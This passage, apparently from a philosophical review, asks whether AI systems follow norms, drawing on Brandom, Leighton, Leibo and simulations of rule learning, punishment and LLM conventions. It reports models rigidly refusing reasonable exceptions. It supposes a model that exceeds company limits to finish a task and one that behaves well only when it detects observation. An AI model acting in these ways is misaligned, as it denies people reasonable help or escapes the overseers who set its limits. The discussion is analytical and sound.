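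Leighton makes a similar distinction more precisely. Norm-sensitivity is the ability to track norms and adjust when something goes wrong, by whatever mechanism. Norm-responsibility is the ability to recognize oneself as bound by norms and to own one's commitments. In one example, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Eiffel Tower. The user explains that she meant Paris, Texas, and the model apologizes and describes the replica tower there. They clear up the misunderstanding in two sentences, as two people might. For Leighton, this is genuine participation in a linguistic practice, but without norm-responsibility.

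Norm-sensitivity includes being able to respond to correction as well as conforming to a rule. Unlike Wittgenstein's pupil, the model changes its answer when someone objects, but Leighton does not take this to show that the model recognizes its mistake.

Marchettoni (2025) argues in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* that an AI system need only be able to play the game of giving and asking for reasons to belong among those who reason with one another. The complexity of its network is no obstacle. This position is natural for a follower of Brandom, who explains norms by what participants do, not by what they are made of. But a critic can ask whether producing a reason on request is the same as giving one.

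### What being accountable would require

According to Brandom (2018), speakers must know what a claim commits them to, what would entitle them to make it and what is incompatible with it. Language models answer questions about all three quite well. Being accountable requires something more, which the example of the robot's dinner service can illustrate.

The robot's commitments would have to persist. Suppose it tells one guest that the soup contains no nuts and later tells another that it does. A waiter who did this would have to admit that he had been wrong at least once. Leighton argues that writing out its reasoning does not put a model in the same position. The model would have to identify the earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as binding and take responsibility for resolving any conflict. Current models may argue for one answer to a dilemma and, after a restart, for the opposite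 one, and nothing makes them reconcile the two. Leighton thinks that adding memory does not solve the problem, because a model can retrieve an old statement without standing by it. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) found something similar when he confronted a model with a stipulated finding that conflicted with one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it did not clearly take back what it had said. This was a close reading of one exchange, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

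Leighton says that the gap is conceptual and that better training will not close it, but limits the claim to current systems. These statements are compatible only if the distinction is conceptual but which side a future machine would be on is still an open question. Suppose an engineer built a system that recorded everything it said, checked each new statement against the record, and withdrew or defended the old one before anyone complained. As far as anyone could observe, it would meet Leighton's three conditions. Leighton could still deny that it owned its commitments, but would then need a way to tell that people own theirs.

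Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs*, argues that a responsible system must also be able to learn from its mistakes when others sanction them. But machines cannot suffer or enjoy anything, so they cannot appreciate a punishment as a punishment or a reward as a reward. This brings the self-maintenance account back into the social view, because such sanctions work only on an agent with something to lose.

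Brandom's example of the hut suggests that a sanction may not have to cause suffering. Barring a man from the festival changes what he is permitted to do, whether or not he minds. A family can likewise forbid the robot to serve soup, and courts fine companies, which feel nothing. A fined company, however, can change its own procedures. A language model that keeps making a mistake can also be corrected, but usually engineers have to retrain it or a user has to edit its instructions.

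Finally, the robot would need the standing to challenge others. If one guest objects that another has started early, the other owes her an answer. The robot can also remark, perhaps correctly, that the family usually waits, but a guest who ignores the remark is rude to the host, not to the robot. People could come to feel that they owed the robot an answer even if the robot itself stayed the same. On Brandom's view, that would matter, because people's statuses depend on how others treat them. But it cannot be sufficient, because children could then give a doll the same standing by agreeing to answer it.

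### Influence without standing

Machines can affect what people regard as normal even if they have no standing to challenge anyone. Redaelli's *Artificial Intelligence and Quasi-Normativity* starts from "digital normativity", Fourneret and Yvert's term for standards that algorithms establish and people then adopt. For example, a judge may come to rely on a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

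Redaelli calls the force of such results quasi-normative. They push people in a certain direction, but they become binding only when people reflect on them and approve. His main example is ultrasound scans in pregnancy. Now that scans are available, declining one is also a choice, so the technology has changed the parents' situation. But no scan can oblige them to act on what it shows.

This is a useful reminder that responsibility stays with the judge and the parents. But reflection is too strict a test for norms in general, because few guests have reflected on why they wait for the host, and the rule binds them anyway. Quasi-normativity also concerns the force that machines have over people, so it is not evidence that a machine follows norms. For example, a speed bump makes drivers slow down but does not itself follow the speed limit.

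### People as pattern completers

All these objections assume that people do something more than complete patterns. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) reverses the comparison and treats people as if they had a language model in their brains. In this model, a person decides what to do by predictive pattern completion. Her brain takes the situation so far and samples a likely continuation, as a language model samples the next word. A guest waits because waiting is the likely continuation, given everything she has learned about dinners.

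Other people's reactions determine which patterns a person learns. Leibo and colleagues adopt Millikan's idea of a convention as a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent. They call behaviour normative if a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite, where a sanction is anything that conveys approval or disapproval. The convention must extend across a large group of strangers, so a rule that exists in only one household is not a norm. They explain what is appropriate among family and friends by the history of the particular people involved instead.

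The theory explains why manners vary with context, are often arbitrary, change over time, and usually guide people without deliberation. It also fits the way engineers now instruct machines. In 2016 researchers worried about how to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone. Leibo and colleagues point out that a robot with a language model already has this information, so one can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would. When such a system fails, it is more likely to have stopped following its assigned role than to lack the information.

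If the theory of Leibo and colleagues is right, Sambrotta's contrast between statistical learning and real norm-following disappears, since people learn statistically too. But Leibo and colleagues say in a footnote that they are offering a useful model, not claiming to describe how people really are. The guest may therefore be more than a pattern completer, even if it is useful to model her as one.

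When the short-sighted host scolds an innocent guest, Leibo and colleagues can explain his mistake as a departure from the usual pattern of scolding. They could not do so if everyone usually scolded the wrong people, an old problem that their theory also faces. They accept that shared standards can sustain bad behaviour, so they don't confuse what is appropriate with what is good. But someone who judges a standard to be bad needs a reason beyond the pattern, and their theory is least informative about how people find one.

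The table compares the conditions that follow from each position.

| Account | Condition for following a norm | Do current systems meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-maintenance | The system keeps itself in existence and has a point of view because of this | No, but a machine that made its own parts might |
| Natural selection | The system conforms in the way that explains its past successes | Partly, though its purpose may be approval and not what its makers intended |
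| Canguilhem | The system can replace its norms when its situation changes | Only with help, since engineers set the standard of error |
| Social view, according to Sambrotta | Others can hold the system to its commitments | No |
| Social view, according to Leighton | Norm-sensitivity for taking part, norm-responsibility for being a full agent | Yes for the first, no for the second |
| Pattern completion, according to Leibo and colleagues | The system has learned the behaviour that a group's sanctions encourage | Largely, with lapses when it loses track of its role |

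## What artificial agents have done with norms in experiments

Experiments mainly record how a system behaves, but most of the conditions in the table concern why it behaves that way. Researchers have built artificial agents that conform to norms, punish those who break them and settle on new conventions. Agents that revise a norm because they judge it inadequate are much harder to find.

### Learning rules by watching others

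Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that work out a group's rules by watching its members. The agents collect apples, worth 1 point each, in a small grid world. Apples grow more slowly when the nearby river is dirty, so somebody has to clean it. Three experienced agents follow five rules, including one that forbids taking apples from another agent's territory and one that requires agents in the cleaner role to clean the river once it is more than 30% dirty. A newcomer starts by giving each of 68 possible rules a probability of 5%, then watches the experienced agents for 300 steps.

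The newcomer assumes that the others want apples but also avoid breaking whatever rules the group has. An agent that passes up an apple therefore provides evidence of a rule against taking it. The following calculation uses Oldenburg and Tan's settings but simplifies their method by looking only one step ahead. Suppose an agent can either take an apple on someone else's territory or walk past it. If there is no rule, taking the apple is worth 1 point more than walking past. If there is a rule, breaking it costs 1 point, so the two options are equally good. The newcomer expects others to choose each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value:

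probability of walking past if there is no rule = 1 ÷ (1 + e) ≈ 0.27
probability of walking past if there is a rule = 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5

When the newcomer sees one agent walk past, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the rule exists:

(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.27) ≈ 0.09

After ten such observations, the probability is about 96%, above the 95% level at which the newcomer begins to obey a rule. If the next agent takes the apple, the probability falls to just under 95%, and the newcomer stops obeying.

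In the experiment, the newcomer learned most of the rules within 300 steps, while earlier methods based on trial and error needed millions. By the end it had identified 83% of the group's rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it had accepted were real. For example, it sometimes concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because the others kept the river clean and it had never seen anyone move in those conditions. It also tended to miss a rule that farmers must pay their cleaner, because farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed.

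Both mistakes come from treating a norm as a kind of regularity. The newcomer expects nearly everyone to comply with a rule if it exists, so it treats every breach as evidence that the rule does not exist. Among people, a breach can also be evidence that a rule exists, as when a dinner guest eats early and then apologises for not waiting. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer has no such evidence, because nobody in these experiments protests, punishes or apologises.

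Each of these agents represents the rule explicitly and plans around it, so it follows rules in Fodor's sense rather than conforming by accident. But Oldenburg and Tan designed the agents to want to comply with any rule they believe in, and gave them no way to question what a rule is for. When three agents started without any rules, they came to share some, many of them pointless, such as standing still when facing east. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that people, unlike their agents, also decide when it makes sense to follow a norm.

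### Pointless rules and punishment

Seemingly pointless rules may have a use. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule "silly" if obeying it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. Their example is the Awá, a hunting people in Brazil, whose men keep their arrows warm in smoke, use only dark feathers and make far more arrows than they need. On nine trips, they used nine of the 402 arrows they carried. The others mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers.

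In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulation, 100 agents meet in pairs, and an outsider decides whether to break a rule at the expense of one of them. The other agent is a bystander who either always punishes breaches or never does, and the outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the potential victim gains 1 point when the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. Staying is therefore worthwhile in a group with 60% punishers, where the victim can expect 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, but not in one with 40%, where the expected result is −0.2. The agents have to estimate the share of punishers from the bystanders they meet, and they leave for good if staying no longer seems worthwhile.

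Silly rules give agents more chances to see who punishes violations, without risking a loss if a bystander doesn't punish. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with agents that were very unsure what share of their group were punishers. The true share was 60%. When nine in ten interactions concerned silly rules and signaling a readiness to punish reduced payoffs only slightly, about 75% of groups still existed after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even if they survived. When the true share of punishers was only 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. But if agents already had a reliable estimate of the share, silly rules only reduced their payoffs.

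Each agent in this simulation is a punisher or a non-punisher from the start, so none learns to punish. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) used agents that have to learn all their behaviour. Each is a neural network that sees coloured pixels and learns by trial and error to increase its reward. A berry is worth 4 points, but one of the 24 kinds is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, the value of every further berry falls to 1 point. The delay makes it hard for the agent to learn which berry caused the drop.

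Agents can also fire a punishing beam, losing 20 points and taking 35 from the target. In one version of the game, an agent that eats the poisonous berry is marked by a change of colour that the others can see, and anyone who hits it receives 35 points, a net gain of 15. Hitting an unmarked agent brings no reward. Punishing therefore raises an agent's score only if more than four out of seven targets are marked, since four gains of 15 points equal three losses of 20. Another version also marks agents that eat one particular harmless berry.

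With this extra taboo, agents learned to punish and to avoid the forbidden berries faster and more reliably, and they did better in the middle stages of learning. The silly rule gave them more practice in hitting marked agents. Once agents punished reliably, others had a reason to avoid the poisonous berry even if they had not discovered it was harmful. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and comply with norms.

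These agents learn both to enforce a rule and to conform to it. But the game sets the rule, marks the offenders and rewards agents for punishing them, and Köster and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about whether the agents understand what a rule is. Like a worker bee that destroys an egg because of its smell, an agent can fire at a marked player without any view about whether the player did anything wrong.

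Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2025), in *Normative Feeling*, let the rule itself evolve. In their simulation, 100 agents eat from a shared supply, and each has its own limit on how much others may take before it punishes them. Punishing takes 0.6 units of energy from the offender and 0.06 from the punisher. Each agent also has a "mood", a number that changes with events and affects how much the agent eats. Evolution determines which events affect mood and how mood affects eating. Without punishment, agents evolved to eat more in a bad mood, and populations exhausted the food and collapsed. With punishment, agents evolved to eat less in a bad mood, because losing energy often meant they had been punished. Some of these populations avoided collapse.

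Anagnou and colleagues also use their results to tighten Westra and colleagues' definition of a normative regularity, adding that the same conditions must allow several stable outcomes. Competition always drove their populations towards eating as much as possible, whereas punishment led to different levels of eating in different populations. The extra condition seems to exclude price wars, which push every shop towards lower prices. It may not exclude the Mormon crickets, since a swarm that eats its stragglers could presumably march in more than one direction. The simulation shows how enforcement can shape an agent's dispositions, but an agent can eat less after losing energy without treating greed as wrong.

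### Conventions among language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models would settle on a convention that nobody had chosen for them. In their main experiment, 24 copies of the same model played a naming game. A program paired them at random, and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained points if they picked the same letter and lost points if they didn't. Each copy could see the results of its last five games, but the instructions did not mention a wider group.

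Flint Ashery and colleagues tried four models, and with three of them the whole group was using the same letter by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. Some letters won more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference at the start. In a version with only two letters, copies almost always kept their letter if they had matched their first partner and switched if they had not. By the third game, however, they were responding differently to histories that were identical except that the two letters were swapped, and repeated play turned this small difference into a group preference.

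Flint Ashery and colleagues then added dissenters that always chose the other letter. If there were enough of them, everyone else switched. It took more dissenters to overturn a letter that groups tended to favour.

The group's convention changed in these trials, but no agent revised a rule. Each copy kept trying to match its next partner, a goal the experimenters had set. Similarly, someone who moves from France to Britain starts driving on the left without concluding that driving on the right was a bad rule. The experiment shows agents forming a convention and conforming to it, but not enforcing it, since the game deducted points for a mismatch and the agents did nothing to one another.

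Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised the game from their training text and reproduced its known outcome. When they described the game to a model, the model identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating any choice that had succeeded. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models treated it as a two-player game. If every pair had stuck to the first letter that worked, the group would never have agreed on a single letter. Memorisation would not explain why groups gave up an established letter when dissenters appeared, or why groups of Llama 3.1 models sometimes gave up a weaker letter without any dissenters.

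This is a good reply about the group, whose choice clearly depends on the history of play, but it does not show where each copy's way of playing comes from. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that a model may know from its training that repeating a successful choice is sensible. People also bring earlier learning to a new game, so such knowledge does not make the convention less real.

### The smoker in the café

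Language models can also complain to one another in words, which vervets and bees cannot do. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) placed ten characters run by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a simulated café for two days. Some liked smoking in public or talking loudly, and others hated these habits. Three were "norm entrepreneurs", who began with norms of their own and tried to spread them. By the end of the second day, every character in all five runs had accepted the norms against smoking indoors and being noisy and was following them.

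One character, Carlos, began as a habitual smoker. When a customer told him his smoke was harmful, he apologised and put out his cigarette. Twelve minutes later he lit another, and a norm entrepreneur told him smoking was forbidden in the café. The program then added "no smoking indoors" to his list of personal norms. The next day he didn't smoke inside, and when another character did, Carlos reminded him of the rule.

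Carlos conforms to a norm and enforces it on someone else, as the children did with the puppet. Unlike the agents in the berry game, he gets no points for this. But Ren and colleagues' program repeatedly prompts each character to look for behaviour that conflicts with its norms and to consider those norms when planning its day. The experiment shows that language models can conform to norms and enforce them when a program prompts them to, but not that they would start correcting one another unprompted.

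The program also makes it very difficult for a character to revise a norm it has already accepted. Before a character accepts a new norm, the program checks that the norm matches the conversation it came from, is not a duplicate, is of the right type and does not conflict with any norm the character already has. It does not check whether the norm is a good one. Carlos could give up smoking indoors because he had only liked smoking and had no norm in favour of it. If another character later gave him an excellent argument for allowing smoking in one room, the program could reject the new norm because it conflicted with his norm against smoking indoors.

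### Exceptions and revisions

Researchers have mostly tested whether language models can see past a rule to its purpose by asking about exceptions. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Zhijing Jin, Sydney Levine and colleagues (2022) asked people and models when it was acceptable to break rules such as not cutting in line. Many people would let a customer go straight to the counter to ask for a spoon, for example, because it hardly delays anyone. Jin and colleagues prompted a model to consider the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose before it answered. Its answers then matched people's judgements better than those of the existing models they tested, by 6.2 points on a standard measure of accuracy.

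Those models are now long out of date, but the problem persisted. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025), Matthew DosSantos DiSorbo, Harang Ju and Sinan Aral found that newer models, including some that were good at reasoning, still stuck to instructions where most people would not. In one case, someone is asked to spend no more than $10 on flour for a friend's cake, but the flour costs $10.01. Most people would buy it, but the models tended to refuse. Asking the models to apply an ethical theory did not help, and asking them to reason step by step helped only a little. Fine-tuning them on people's decisions and the reasons for them worked much better, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of cases. Models released since then may be less rigid.

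The benefit of including reasons suggests that the models learned something more general than a list of approved exceptions. But buying the flour leaves the $10 limit in place for next time, just as the diabetic guest who eats a piece of bread leaves the rule about waiting in place. These tests also count an answer as correct if it agrees with what most people say, so a model that rejected the majority's standard for a good reason would lose marks. They therefore measure how well a model conforms to people's judgements about exceptions, which is useful to know but is not evidence that the model revises rules.

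Levine's more recent work explains why the two abilities are related. *I Know I Should*, by Leibo, Levine and colleagues, summarises her view that people use moral rules as shortcuts to agreements that would benefit everyone, because negotiating every case would take too long. People can then override a rule in an unusual case, or replace it if it stops being a good shortcut. On this view, someone who can say why the spoon is an exception already has some of what she needs to criticise the rule. According to the same summary, it is still debated whether systems built like current ones can acquire competence with norms.

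A machine that can't revise its norms may also help outdated ones persist. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses a method that trains machines to behave acceptably using examples from texts such as children's stories. Stories that are ten or twenty years old may contain ideas about parenting that people have since given up, and robots trained on them could keep spreading those ideas. This concern is based on argument rather than experimental results.

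### A model that exceeds its authority

Failures to conform also matter outside research on norms. For example, a company might shelve the release of a new model because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the company's limits on its behavior.

The tests would be good evidence that the model did not reliably conform to those limits. A norm would still have applied to the model, because the company had set a limit, which is at least a derived norm, and only something to which a norm applies can break it. The model could also still be capable of following rules, since people who understand a rule sometimes break it. A contractor who knocks down the wrong wall may have misread the plan, forgotten it or decided that he knew better. To tell which of these a model's failure resembles, one would need to know how it interpreted its instructions and why it went beyond them.

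Exceeding a limit is also different from revising it. If the contractor thinks the plan is a mistake, he can say so and ask for a new one. A model that exceeded its limits to finish a task might have treated them as obstacles without considering whether they were justified. Even perfect compliance in every test would not have shown that the model was following the rule, just as compliance doesn't show this about the guest who isn't hungry. Whether the model was following the rule hardly matters for the company's decision, because an unreliable model can do damage whether or not it understands its limits.

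The company's response wouldn't settle whether the model is accountable either. Withholding a model from the public resembles barring a man from the festival, but it also resembles keeping a faulty car off the market. It would be more like barring the man if the model could recognise the decision as a response to what it had done, and could change its conduct or contest the decision.

### Why behaviour does not settle the dispute

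If a future model passed every test described so far, a defender of the self-maintenance account could still say that nothing was at stake for it. Millikan would ask how it came to behave that way, and Sambrotta would ask whether anyone could hold it to its commitments. We cannot decide between these views from a transcript of the model's answers, because they disagree about which other facts matter. A transcript is also finite, so it fits more than one rule, as the fifty dinners did.

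Some results could still change how plausible each view is. Researchers could use the berry game to test whether agents punish a breach of the rule or only react to the colour that marks a player. Suppose the game sometimes marked the wrong player, and another agent saw the mark but had also seen that player eat only permitted berries. If that agent didn't fire, although hitting the player would earn it 15 points, it would be distinguishing deserved punishment from punishment that only earns points. If agents learned to do this without any reward for it, it would be harder to argue that they only react to signals. Researchers could also study the networks' internal computations, as Nanda and colleagues did with addition. If a model stayed within its limits only because it detected signs that someone was watching, it would be conforming for the wrong reason, even if its record was good.

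A test of revision would have to let a model change one of its own rules for future cases. Researchers could then present objections that its makers had not foreseen, some good and others only well phrased. To pass, the model would have to change the rule in response to the good objections only, apply the change in later cases, and restore the old rule if someone showed that an objection was based on a mistake. Consistent success would count strongly against the claim that machines can only learn under a fixed standard. A model that sided with whoever argued last would support the claim, at least for models of that kind.

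The self-maintenance account is harder to test, but experiments could still provide evidence about it. Researchers could compare two groups of robots that run the same language model, where only one group has to repair and power itself to keep working. If only the self-maintaining robots kept promises that put them at a disadvantage and took one another's complaints seriously, there would be some reason to think that a stake in one's own survival matters for social norms. If both groups did equally well, defenders of the account could still insist that the robots without such a stake were only imitating norm-following, but they would have to explain what having a stake adds.
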